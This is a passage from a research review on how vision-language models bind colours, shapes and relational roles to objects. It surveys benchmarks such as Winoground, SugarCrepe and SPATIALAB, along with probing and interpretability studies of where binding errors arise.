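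That model adjusts its own amount of reasoning, and in conjunction search it scored 0.98 while typically generating about five tokens. The reasoning model o4-mini, by contrast, scored barely above chance. Visible deliberation was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for getting the pairing right.

Claude Opus 4.8 did badly on another task, in which it hardly reasoned. Asked whether there was a tilted bar in displays containing only vertical ones, it was right in 51 of 100 trials, which is about chance. GPT-5.5 was right in all 100, but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when it looked for a vertical bar among tilted ones. This suggests that reasoning too little can reduce accuracy. But tilt is a single feature, so reporting a tilted bar that isn't there is a recognition error rather than a binding error.

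### A comparison with 1,250 people

In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) had people and models search the same images for a target, which few earlier studies had done. The target was a plain yellow square, or a yellow cube in three-dimensional scenes, among 3 to 255 other objects, and it was absent from half of the images. The researchers created 6,300 images across nine kinds of search. They showed a selection to each of 1,250 people and, in August 2025, ran every image ten times through each of three Google models: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning switched off, and Gemma 3 27B. All three are small, cheap models that answered without reasoning, so the results show how such models perform under those conditions and are only weak evidence about frontier models.

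When the target had a unique colour, the models made errors on fewer than 5% of images at every display size. In the harder conjunction searches, the error rate reached 40–50% in large displays. The searches that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between human and model error rates across the 18 combinations of search type and 2D or 3D scene. This correlation need not mean that people and models work alike. Any system will find an object with a unique colour more easily than one that resembles all its neighbours, and that difference alone would produce much of the correlation.

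One task was to find a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares. A second version added blue circles but kept the total number of objects the same. People found the second version easier, probably because they ignored everything blue, which left 42 yellow circles to check instead of 64 in a display of 128 objects. The models found the second version harder, so they apparently did not narrow the search by colour.

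The models also tended to give the same answer whether or not the target was present. With 256 objects in the simpler conjunction search, they missed the yellow square in at most 9% of the images that had one, but reported one in more than half of the images that did not. In the hardest 3D search, they missed up to 79% of the targets and almost never raised a false alarm. Illusory conjunctions could explain the false alarms in the first search, since the images contained both yellow objects and squares. But a bias toward answering "yes" in crowded displays could also explain them, and this is plausible because the models showed the opposite bias in the 3D search.

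Coarse vision may have contributed as well. Gemma 3's usual 256 visual tokens would leave only one for each object in the largest displays.

### Photographs of similar objects

Tests can separate wrong pairings from other errors by checking whether a wrong answer is correct for another object in the image. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, collected 524 photographs that each show three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars or cups, in different colours. They asked 9,580 questions, such as "What colour is the leftmost car?" and "What colour is the car to the right of the red one?" They counted a wrong answer as misbinding if it gave the colour of another object in the group.

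Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash made misbinding errors on 5.8% of all questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus on 9.3%. Both answered about 80% of the questions correctly. Five smaller open models had misbinding rates between 14% and 34%.

When a wrong answer matched another object, that object was usually an immediate neighbour of the target (78% of the time for the Gemini model and 85% for the Qwen model). Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete, but the effect is smaller than it looks. In a row of n objects, a randomly chosen other object is next to the target with probability 2/n on average. Three quarters of the groups had only three objects, so random choice would pick a neighbour about 60% of the time.

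A further test raises doubts about how many of these errors are wrong pairings. Xu and colleagues cropped the photographs to the target object and asked for its colour again. If a model had taken the colour from a neighbouring object, removing that object should have prevented the error.

| Model | Misbinding, full photograph | Misbinding, cropped to the target |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.3% | 15.2% |
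| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.2% | 9.0% |

More than half of the errors by LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, disappeared in the crops, as expected if neighbouring objects interfere. The error rate did not fall for the two stronger models. Some of their answers probably matched a neighbour by coincidence, as when a model calls a dark blue car black and the car beside it is black. The crops do not rule out binding errors, because they sometimes included part of a neighbour, and cropping removes context and changes the size of the object. But 5.8% and 9.3% are better read as rough upper limits on the rate of wrong pairings between similar objects than as measurements of it.

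Models make far more errors in much more crowded scenes. In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) used 3,402 multiple-choice questions about the attributes of a target object, in images with an average of 48 other objects of the same kind. A question might identify a plant by the stripes on its pot and then ask about its leaves. On real photographs, people answered 89.3% correctly. The best model, GPT-5 at medium reasoning, scored 52.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both at low reasoning, scored about 46%. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of question would score 34.3%.

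These questions require more than binding. The model has to understand a long description, find the object that fits it, and then read off the attribute. Mundra and colleagues drew a box around the target to remove the first two steps. Accuracy rose by 15.5 percentage points on average, but no model exceeded about 65%. Greying out the surroundings, which leaves fewer similar objects in view, also helped most models. Interference is therefore probably part of the problem, though the greying also makes the target stand out.

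The models were wrong about the pillow's type in 26% of cases and about its colour in 78%, which also suggests that they were looking at the wrong pillow. Nearby pillows tend to be of the same type, so a model that looks at the wrong one will often still get the type right, but will usually get the colour wrong. However, colour questions may also be harder, and the benchmark does not record whether a wrong colour belonged to another pillow.

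Switching from low to high reasoning effort made little difference. On a sample of 800 questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 53.3% to 56.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 53.8% to 53.2%.

### Do letters and shapes predict errors in real scenes?

Displays of letters and shapes have a clear advantage over photographs because nothing about a T suggests that it should be red. In real scenes, a model can often guess an object's colour from what the object is. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, asked small open models about the colours of objects in photographs, with three options per question, and then replaced the photographs with plain grey images. Accuracy for one model, Idefics2, fell from 77% to 54%, still far above the 33% expected from random guessing. A good score on familiar scenes can therefore overstate how well a model binds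 attributes to objects.

Letter displays are also easier than real scenes because the letters are sharp, do not overlap and come in only two colours and two shapes. Real objects are partly hidden, vary in size and have attributes, such as patterns, that are hard to recognise even in isolation. Results on realistic artificial images may not carry over to real photographs either. Mundra and colleagues also included AI-generated pictures of crowded rooms in their test, and the two newer Gemini models scored 72–73% on these, about 25 points higher than on real photographs. Most other models showed no such gap. The researchers ruled out the order and choice of answer options as the cause but could not explain the gap.

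The relationship between performance on letters and performance on photographs is hard to measure directly, because the models that did nearly perfectly on letters were not given the photograph tests. LLaVA-1.5 did very poorly on Campbell and colleagues' displays and had the highest misbinding rate on photographs, but it is weak at most visual tasks. The safest inference is that a model that mixes up red Ts and black Ts on a white background will probably also mix up objects in real scenes, where they are harder to tell apart. Passing the letter test shows only that a model can keep pairings straight under good conditions, and it may still fail in a crowded room.

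Binding errors have become rare in frontier models for letter displays of up to 32 items. These studies did not test GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 on the displays of 100 or 256 items where older and smaller models failed, so their limit is unknown. In photographs of a few similar objects, good models probably make wrong pairings in at most several percent of their answers. In scenes with dozens of similar objects, models often give the wrong attribute, but some of these errors come from poor recognition or trouble finding the target, and no test has yet separated them from binding errors. Claude Opus 4.8 found the red T with almost no reasoning, and extra reasoning barely helped the Gemini models in crowded photographs, so there is little support for the idea that models avoid binding errors only when they reason at length. These figures may already be too pessimistic, because OpenAI, Google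 and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

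## Binding objects to their roles in a relation

The best models now rarely confuse a red T with a black one. But a letter's colour and shape are in the same place, so a single visual token can carry both, while a relation involves at least two places. "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" have the same animals and action but different roles. To tell these scenes apart, a model has to combine information from two parts of the image and track which animal is chasing the other. People usually seem to do this by attending to the objects in turn.

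### Three kinds of relation

Some relations are symmetric. If the cup is next to the plate, the plate is next to the cup, so there are no roles to reverse. A model can still relate the cup to the wrong object, for example by reporting that the cup is next to the bowl.

Other relations, such as chasing, holding, containing and supporting, are directed, which means that swapping the objects changes the meaning. For example, a cup on a tray is different from a tray on a cup. These relations do not depend on where the viewer stands. Four objects form 6 unordered pairs but 12 ordered pairs, so a model must distinguish twice as many possibilities when a relation is directed.

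Viewpoint-dependent relations, such as "left of", also need a viewer. Suppose Ann and Bob face each other across a table. If the cup is left of the plate for Ann, the plate is left of the cup for Bob:

left(cup, plate; Ann) = left(plate, cup; Bob).

If a model is asked for Ann's view and answers that the plate is on the left, that answer alone doesn't show whether the model swapped the roles or bound them correctly from Bob's side.

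A model can get a relation wrong in two further ways. It may misjudge geometry, such as by placing a book on the correct side of the bed but much too far away, or it may show language bias, giving the usual answer regardless of what the image contains. Changing one thing at a time helps to separate the causes of an error. Supplying the correct viewpoint should remove a viewpoint error but not a binding error, and an answer that stays the same when the image changes suggests language bias.

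### Winoground and ARO

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of role reversal. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model rates how well each caption fits each image. It earns the text score if it rates the right caption higher for each image, the image score if it rates the right image higher for each caption, and the group score if it does both.

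To earn the group score, a model must rate both correct combinations above both wrong ones. Four random ratings can fall in 24 orders, 4 of which meet this condition, so a model that rates at random has a one in six chance of earning the score.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| VinVL (best group score) | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
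| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |

All 17 models had group scores below chance. A model can score this low without understanding the relations backwards, because one that prefers the same image whichever caption it gets will fail every item, while random ratings will sometimes pass. Thrush and colleagues found signs of this preference in items whose two images came from the same photo series, where most models had a group score of zero.

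Winoground only partly tests roles. In 141 items the captions swap objects, as in "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". Another 233 swap other words, such as "sits" and "stands" in a caption about a person and a dog, which is closer to attribute binding. The remaining 26 do both. On the object swaps alone, VinVL's group score was 14.18 and people's was 88.65, so the gap was just as large. But Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why is Winoground Hard?* that the items also require common sense and spotting small, out-of-focus objects, so a model can fail an item without making a binding error.

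Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, introduced a much larger test called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). Its relation part has 23,937 cases covering 48 relations. Each case pairs a photograph, cropped to the two objects, with two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing gives 50%. CLIP chose the correct caption for 56% of spatial relations and 61% of verbs, while BLIP did so for 66% of spatial relations and 56% of verbs.

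The researchers also shuffled the words of ordinary captions and found that most models still matched the captions to photographs almost as well. If no two captions in a collection differ only in word order, a model can find the right caption from a list of the objects alone. Training on this kind of matching therefore does little to teach models which object plays which role, such as which animal is eating and which is being eaten.

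### Guessing from the text alone

You can reject the caption "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the photograph. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how well two programs could pick the right caption without using the images. One rated each sentence's plausibility and the other its grammar. On 9 of the 10 tasks in existing tests, including ARO's, at least one of these programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

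If a model can pass a test on plausibility alone, a score near 50% is strong evidence that the model makes little use of word order. The flaw matters more for high scores, because a model may have earned them without using the image.

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove the flaw. They had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions and discarded those that happened to be true of the image. They then selected a subset in which the two programs favoured the right caption only about 50% of the time. For example, where the right caption has a man swinging a tennis racket while a group watches, the wrong one has the group swinging and the man watching. An older method had produced "Group swinging tennis racket while man of people watches".

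| How the wrong caption differs | Best CLIP model | People |
|---|---|---|
| A different object | 97% | 100% |
| A different relation | 75% | 97% |
| The same objects, swapped | 67% | 99% |

The best CLIP models almost always detected a wrong object but did much worse at detecting when the right objects had swapped places. This is what we would expect if a model recognises the objects but does not bind them to their roles.

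SugarCrepe also changed the verdict on a proposed remedy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had fine-tuned CLIP with reordered captions as wrong answers, which raised its score on ARO's relations from 63% to 81%. Hsieh and colleagues repeated this kind of training with swapped captions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 69% to 94% on swaps made the older way, but only from 71% to 76% on SugarCrepe's. Most of the apparent gain came from learning to spot badly made captions. (People scored 100% on the older swaps and 99.5% on the new ones, so the new captions are not inherently harder to judge.)

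SugarCrepe's captions still contain clues that let a model often choose the right one without the image. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a captioning model and tested it on SugarCrepe without the images. It scored 82.4% on average, compared with 72.9% for a CLIP model that was given the images. On swapped objects, the scores were 74% and 61%. SugarCrepe's selection process had removed only the clues that two particular programs could use. Udandarao and colleagues therefore recommend testing models on matching captions to images and images to captions, as in Winoground. A model that doesn't use the images must choose the same caption for both images in a pair, so its text score on Winoground is zero.

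Larger contrastive models have not solved Winoground. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a group score of 13.25, still below chance, for SigLIP 2-Giant, a much newer model of the same type as CLIP. Models that generate text do better. According to *Test-Time Matching* (2025), the best earlier result was 58.75, from GPT-4V with carefully designed prompts. The same paper introduces a score based on matching the whole group at once, along with a method that sets new records. Because two captions and two images can be paired in only two ways, guessing would be right half the time on such a score, so the results are not directly comparable with the original ones.

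Frontier models from 2026 appear to have no published scores on Winoground, ARO or SugarCrepe. The 58.75 score comes from a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence of how well current models handle role reversal.

### Relations in a single photograph

Newer tests mostly concern spatial relations. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 25 models on 1,400 questions about real images, which contain 21 objects on average. With four options per question, people answered 87.6% correctly and the best model, InternVL3.5-72B, answered 54.9% correctly. Without options, people scored 64.9% and the best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9%. Since people also lost more than 20 points without options, some of the models' errors in that format probably reflect vague questions or strict marking. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and many are small, so the scores don't represent frontier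 models.

The results by category suggest that binding is not the main difficulty. When given answer options, GPT-5-mini scored 63% on relative position, the category closest to assigning objects to roles, but only 49% on three-dimensional geometry and 45% on size and scale. Several other models also did best on relative position. But the categories may differ in difficulty for people too. A typical question also has a chain of about two relations, such as an object to the left of a second one that is behind a third, so a wrong answer about position could come from confusing the roles or from misjudging the depth.

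In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied relation hallucination, in which a model reports a relation that the image does not show. They asked three commercial models the same questions about photographs shown upright and rotated by 90 degrees. The table gives accuracy on yes/no questions from three existing tests, first for the upright photographs and then for the rotated ones.

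| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRel | 89.8% → 58.8% | 90.9% → 53.3% | 64.0% → 30.5% |
| R-Bench | 80.2% → 78.5% | 76.0% → 48.9% | 79.7% → 72.7% |
| Reefknot | 76.6% → 73.0% | 75.4% → 71.7% | 72.3% → 65.2% |

The scoring may make some of these drops look more severe than they are. Turning a picture 90 degrees clockwise moves its left side to the top, so a cup that was left of a plate is now above it. Shin and colleagues marked the answers as if the picture were still upright, because people mentally correct for the rotation. A model that accurately described the rotated picture would lose marks.

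Telling GPT-5.1 about the rotation barely helped. When Shin and colleagues used a small program to detect the rotation and turn the picture upright, GPT-5.1 came within half a point of its original accuracy on every type of Reefknot question. The objects, roles and questions stayed the same, so the errors that disappeared came from choosing the wrong "up", a viewpoint error. But Shin and colleagues tried this correction only on Reefknot, where GPT-5.1's accuracy had fallen by a few points with rotation, and not on MMRel, where it had fallen by 31.

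Noise had smaller and less consistent effects. On multiple-choice questions from Reefknot, a mild blur reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy from 74% to 62% for spatial relations and from 95% to 92% for actions. Blur removes the details a model needs to recognise objects and judge positions, so this is weak evidence of binding errors. On R-Bench, four kinds of corruption left accuracy between 78% and 81%, about the same as on clean images. (The paper reports drops of 9 to 12 points there, but it subtracts from the clean score on MMRel.)

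DeepSeek-Janus, a small open model, probably shows language bias. It scored exactly 64.66% on R-Bench whether the pictures were upright, turned clockwise or anticlockwise. The simplest explanation is that it gave the same answers each time and made little use of the pictures.

### Relations from someone else's viewpoint

In *Communicating about Space*, Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026) put two copies of a model in the same simulated room, each with a picture from a different position. One had to answer a question and could exchange messages with the other for up to ten rounds. The test has 1,250 questions about 899 rooms. On 250 of these questions, pairs of people answered 95.2% correctly, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning, answered 71.8% correctly.

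Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Gemini 3 Pro identified objects that appeared in both pictures 92% of the time. On questions about which object was closest to or farthest from another, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning was right 88% of the time and GPT-5.2 74%. On questions about the direction of an unseen object from the answering model's position, GPT-5.2 was right 52% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 46%, where guessing would give 25%. When the models had to judge whether a map of the room was correct, even the best were close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people scored 94%.

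Distance is symmetric and does not depend on the viewpoint, but direction changes with the viewpoint. Both tasks required the models to combine the same kind of pictures through the same kind of conversation, so poor recognition or communication alone would not explain why they did so much worse on direction. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on distance by 16 points but did not improve it on direction or maps, which supports this interpretation. The most likely weakness is converting "left of the sofa" from the other model's view into one's own. Sikarwar and colleagues also blame geometric reasoning, along with failures to match objects across the two views. Such a mismatch resembles a binding error, since a model may attach its partner's description to the wrong chair. However, Gemini 3 Pro matched objects well but still did badly on direction.

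Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Contextual Observer Grounding*, tried to separate the steps. Models received up to 30 pictures of a simulated house and a sentence about where someone had seen an object, and had to point to where the object should be, though it was usually not in the pictures. In one condition, the model had to infer the speaker's position from an activity. For example, the speaker saw a book to the left of the bed while replacing a bulb. In another, the sentence also named the floor lamp that held the bulb. In the last, the model got a single picture from the speaker's position instead.

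| Model | Position inferred | Position stated | View given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| MolmoPoint-8B | 0.294 | 0.282 | 0.237 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.372 | 0.364 | 0.232 |

The numbers are average errors as a fraction of the picture's width. Naming the lamp made almost no difference to any model, so working out where the speaker stood was not the main obstacle. Providing the speaker's view reduced GPT-5.4's error by 39%, which suggests imagining that view was a large part of the problem. But this also replaced as many as 30 pictures with one, and the simpler input may account for some of the improvement.

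Even with the right view, GPT-5.4 was off by about 97 pixels on average in a picture 512 pixels wide. A model is unlikely to confuse the roles in a sentence about one book and one bed, so most of this error is probably geometric. The measure can't confirm that, because a book on the wrong side of the bed can produce the same error as a book too far to the left.

### Which relations models now handle

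Good models from 2025 and 2026 usually handle relations they can read directly from one clear, upright picture. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 90% of MMRel's questions correctly. Models can often judge which objects are close together, even from two views. They remain unreliable when left and right depend on someone else's position, and the best models in the two-view test could not reliably judge a map of the room. These failures have more to do with viewpoint and geometry than with binding.

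It is harder to judge whether models reverse roles in actions. GPT-5.1's 95% on Reefknot's action questions is encouraging, but a model could answer that a man is riding a horse without binding the roles, because it knows that most photographs of the two show them that way. To settle this, researchers would need to test current models on a large set of paired photographs that show the same objects with their roles swapped, and have the models match captions to photographs in both directions.

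The weakness in handling viewpoint matters less for computer-use agents than for a robot that takes instructions from someone across the room, who sees the scene from a different viewpoint. A screenshot has only one viewpoint and is nearly always upright.

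## Competing explanations of binding errors in models

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for binding errors. Training may not reward a model for matching features and relations to the right objects. The image encoder may lose these matches, or keep them in a form that the rest of the model does not use. Objects that share features may interfere with each other. Or the model may keep track of objects with internal pointers that sometimes point to the wrong object. These explanations call for different remedies, from new training data to a new encoder.

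### Training that does not reward pairing

CLIP's training shows how a model can do well without binding. For each image, the contrastive loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+\dots+e^{s_N}}$$

where s₁ is the scaled similarity between the image and its own caption, and s₂ to s_N are its similarities to the other captions in the batch. (A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way.) Suppose the right caption is "a red cup and a blue bowl" and the others describe dogs, beaches and football matches. A model that merely lists what is in the image will score the right caption far above the rest. Its loss is then close to zero, and learning which object is red can hardly lower it further.

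But if the batch also contains "a blue cup and a red bowl", a model without binding gives both captions the same score, so the fraction cannot exceed 1/2 and the loss cannot fall below log 2 (about 0.69). Captions drawn at random from the internet rarely include such a close match, though, so training rarely penalises a wrong pairing.

In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) describe an effect of this kind of training that they call concept association bias. They placed pictures of two different fruits or vegetables side by side and had models complete a sentence such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is", with five colours to choose from. When the lemon was next to an eggplant, CLIP chose purple. The word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow in the picture, so a caption that adds "purple" covers more of the picture than one that adds "yellow".

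| Model and how it chooses | Colour of the named object | Colour of the other object |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, caption matching | 1% | 93% |
| BLIP, caption matching | 9% | 88% |
| BLIP, text generation | 44% | 47% |
| BLIP-2 with a larger language model | 60% | 38% |
| OFA, text generation | 86% | 8% |

CLIP's 1% accuracy is too low to be explained by a loss of pairing alone. A model that detected only that yellow and purple were present would choose the right colour about half the time. CLIP came close to that when Yamada and colleagues used unnatural colours, such as a red lemon beside a green eggplant. It chose the right colour 44% of the time and the other object's colour 52% of the time. The results with unnatural colours therefore show the missing binding, and those with natural colours also show a preference for captions that cover the whole picture.

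OFA was trained only to predict the next token, whereas BLIP was also trained with contrastive matching. The table therefore suggests that contrastive training causes the errors, but the models also differ in other ways, including how much their image and text processing interact. OFA might also have done well simply because it had learned that lemons are usually yellow. Yamada and colleagues found something similar when they added a small network to CLIP and trained it to answer questions about photographs. The model stopped giving the other object's colour, but when objects had unnatural colours it was right only 22% of the time, and about 70% of its answers were colours that neither object had.

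The argument applies less to VLMs that generate text. To continue "a red" for a picture of a red cup and a blue bowl, a model has to choose between "cup" and "bowl". Without binding, it can do no better than even odds, so training on captions that describe two objects rewards correct pairing. But many captions mention only one object or describe typical pairings, and training on these helps a model learn what is typical more than it helps the model learn to check the picture.

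### Information that is lost or not read out

A model cannot pair features correctly if its encoder has discarded the pairing. Researchers usually look for such information by training a probe on the encoder's output, but a probe that fails may just be too simple. Huang and colleagues make this precise by expanding their measure of binding information:

$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z)$$

where H(O) is the uncertainty about which objects are in the scene, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of the representation Z. In their test pictures, H(O) was 39.9 bits. A probe's average loss can never be lower than H(O|Z), so subtracting that loss from H(O) gives a minimum for the binding information. The true amount may be higher.

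Researchers trained three probes on the summary token of DINOv2. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the token's numbers, a quadratic probe also multiplies the numbers in pairs, and a deep probe is a small neural network.

| Probe | Binding information found | Share of the total | Share after subtracting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
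| Deep | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |

The linear probe recovers almost nothing about pairing from the summary token beyond the features themselves. The quadratic probe recovers most of what the deep one does. It still works fairly well when it must score each object as the product of a colour part and a shape part, using the same colour part for every red object. The summary token thus seems to encode much of the pairing in products of features, which a weighted sum cannot detect.

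*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that, for scenes of two objects, linear probes could name the colour of a given shape with 96% accuracy from CLIP's single image vector and 100% accuracy from its text vector. But CLIP itself was right only 50–56% of the time when choosing between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. Both vectors encoded which colour went with which shape, but they did so in forms that did not match.

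A simple repair supports this reading. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and multiplied its text vectors by a single matrix, trained with swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on one set of artificial scenes and from 63% to 82% on ARO's relations. The ARO gain is weaker evidence because ARO's wrong captions are often implausible, so a model can reject them without using the image. It can't do this when the captions differ only in the colours of two plain shapes, since both are equally plausible.

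Chance accuracy of 12% is too low a baseline for the 96% figure, because a probe that detects only which two colours are present can guess the right one half the time. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained an encoder to record only which features were present, probes still reached 66% on its image vectors. The gap between 66% and 96% shows that CLIP's image vector contains some binding information, at least for two objects. With more objects, accuracy fell to around 60%. Huang and colleagues' pictures held 18 objects each, which may be why a linear probe found so little binding information there, although the encoder was also different.

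*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) compared ways of reading the same output from SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP that produces 729 patch tokens for each image. Each image contained one small target, such as a red circle, among 10 to 50 other objects, some sharing its colour and others its shape. One probe read the average of all the tokens, and another read the encoder's summary vector. A third, the foveated probe, named after the part of the retina that sees most sharply, learned how much weight to give each token before adding them up. An oracle probe read only the tokens at the target's true location.

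For each picture, the researchers made a second one in which the target and another object had swapped colours or shapes. The totals of each colour and shape stayed the same, so a probe could not succeed by counting features. It scored a point only if it identified the target in both pictures.

| Reading method | Both artificial pictures right | Both questions about a photograph right |
|---|---|---|
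| Chance | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Summary vector | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Average of all tokens | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Foveated probe | 93.5% | 17.0% |
| Oracle | 99.3% | 33.0% |

Averaging the tokens dilutes the evidence about the target. If changing the target alters M of the N tokens, the average moves by only M/N of the mean change in those tokens. The target was 14 pixels wide, the same as a patch, so it overlapped at most four of the 729 patches. Even if all four tokens changed, the average would move by only about half a percent of their mean change, while differences in the other objects would also shift it. All the probes were nearly perfect when the target appeared alone.

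For photographs, the probes answered pairs of questions about the colours of different objects of the same kind. The foveated probe did about four times as well as the global ones, but even the oracle got only a third of the pairs right. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of the low accuracy to unreliable colour labels and objects with several colours. The result supports the same conclusion as the artificial scenes, but much less strongly.

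These results seem to conflict with another experiment by Koishigarina and colleagues, in which a linear probe on CLIP's image vector detected whether a red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes, with over 80% accuracy for up to 35 objects. But feature counts alone could reveal the target, because red objects outnumber cubes only when the red sphere is present. The swapped pictures in the foveated study rule out this shortcut, so they are the better test of whether a single vector preserves pairing when there are many objects, and they suggest that it mostly doesn't.

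A VLM normally receives the patch tokens, so when it makes a binding error on a clear, simple scene, the pairing has probably reached the language model. Information can still be missing for less favourable images. Huang and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors held 48% of the binding information beyond what the features provide at 224 pixels and 56% at 336 pixels. The vectors also held less of it when objects hid one another. A VLM that merges many patches into each token may also lose pairings that the encoder preserved.

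### Interference between similar objects

If the pairing reaches the language model, the binding error must arise afterwards. Campbell and colleagues had argued from behaviour that objects with shared features interfere with each other. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for this interference inside three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3.

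They began by finding a concept vector for each colour and for each combination of colour and shape. For "red square", they averaged the visual tokens covering red squares in many positions, subtracted the average of all tokens, and scaled the result to length one. To check that the models use these vectors, they replaced one with another in every visual token h:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v_A)\,v_A+(h\cdot v_A)\,v_B$$

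The middle term removes concept A, and the last term adds the same amount of concept B. Replacing red with blue made a model describe a red rose as blue. Across 300 such changes to photographs, the models reported the new colour 85–96% of the time. Changing one coloured shape into another without disturbing a third object worked 78% of the time in Qwen, 75% in Gemma and 36% in InternVL.

Vectors taken directly from linear probes changed the colour that Qwen and Gemma reported only 4% of the time, although the probes had learned to detect the same colours. The probes had found colour information in directions the models barely use.

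The vectors for a purple heart and a purple star are closer together than those for a purple heart and a green star. Savietto and colleagues predicted that such similarity would cause errors in visual search. They asked models whether a given object was present in displays of 2 to 40 shapes, and measured the cosine similarity between its vector and that of the most similar distractor. When they grouped trials by similarity, the correlation with accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 for displays containing the target, and between −0.69 and −0.88 for displays without it. Similar distractors made the models more likely to miss targets that were there and to report targets that weren't.

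The steering shows that the vectors affect what a model reports, but the link between overlap and errors is only a correlation. Some of that correlation may come from crowding, since a crowded display is more likely to contain a close match to the target. Grouping trials also hides the variation within each group, which makes a correlation look stronger. Because overlap depends mainly on whether two objects share a colour or shape, any account in which similar distractors are harder to reject would predict the same pattern.

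The measure also doesn't isolate binding errors. An illusory purple heart needs two distractors, one to supply the purple and another to supply the heart, but the measure uses similarity to only the closest one. A model that mistakes a purple star for a purple heart has misrecognised a shape rather than combined features from two objects. A more direct test would be to increase or reduce the overlap inside a model and see whether wrong pairings become more or less common.

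### How language models tag what belongs together

The remaining explanation starts from how models get the pairing right. Language models also have to pair items correctly in text. If a text says that Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand, a model asked for Bob's city has to answer "Bangkok", not "Paris".

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this by tagging both members of a pair with the same binding ID. This is a vector that marks two things as belonging together but contains nothing about what they are. If b₀ and b₁ are the IDs of the first and second pairs, the model represents the text roughly as

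Alice + b₀, France + b₀′, Bob + b₁, Thailand + b₁′.

(The prime marks show that names and countries carry different versions of the same ID.) To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose ID matches Bob's. Adding the vectors preserves the pairing because each sum stays in its own token. If the model added all four tokens together, the IDs could no longer show which name went with which country.

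Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing the internal vectors of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. When they swapped the two countries' IDs, the model's accuracy at giving the right country fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping the names' IDs had the same effect. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%, since the IDs matched again. Random vectors of the same size made almost no difference. Swapping the text positions of the two names, or of the two countries, without changing their IDs also had little effect.

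A system that tags objects with IDs can still confuse them if the IDs are too similar. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs IDs that were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, as if the model were guessing between the two pairs.

A later study, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), found that models encode the order in which items appear, and that changing this order information changes the binding. A model may therefore assign binding IDs by order as it reads, and keep them even if the items later move. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models combine several methods, including finding an item by its place in the order and by its content.

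### Pointing to places in an image

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found similar tags in Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, but these tags, which they call position IDs, stand for places in the image. They gave the model a picture of coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one of them, and the model had to describe the remaining shape.

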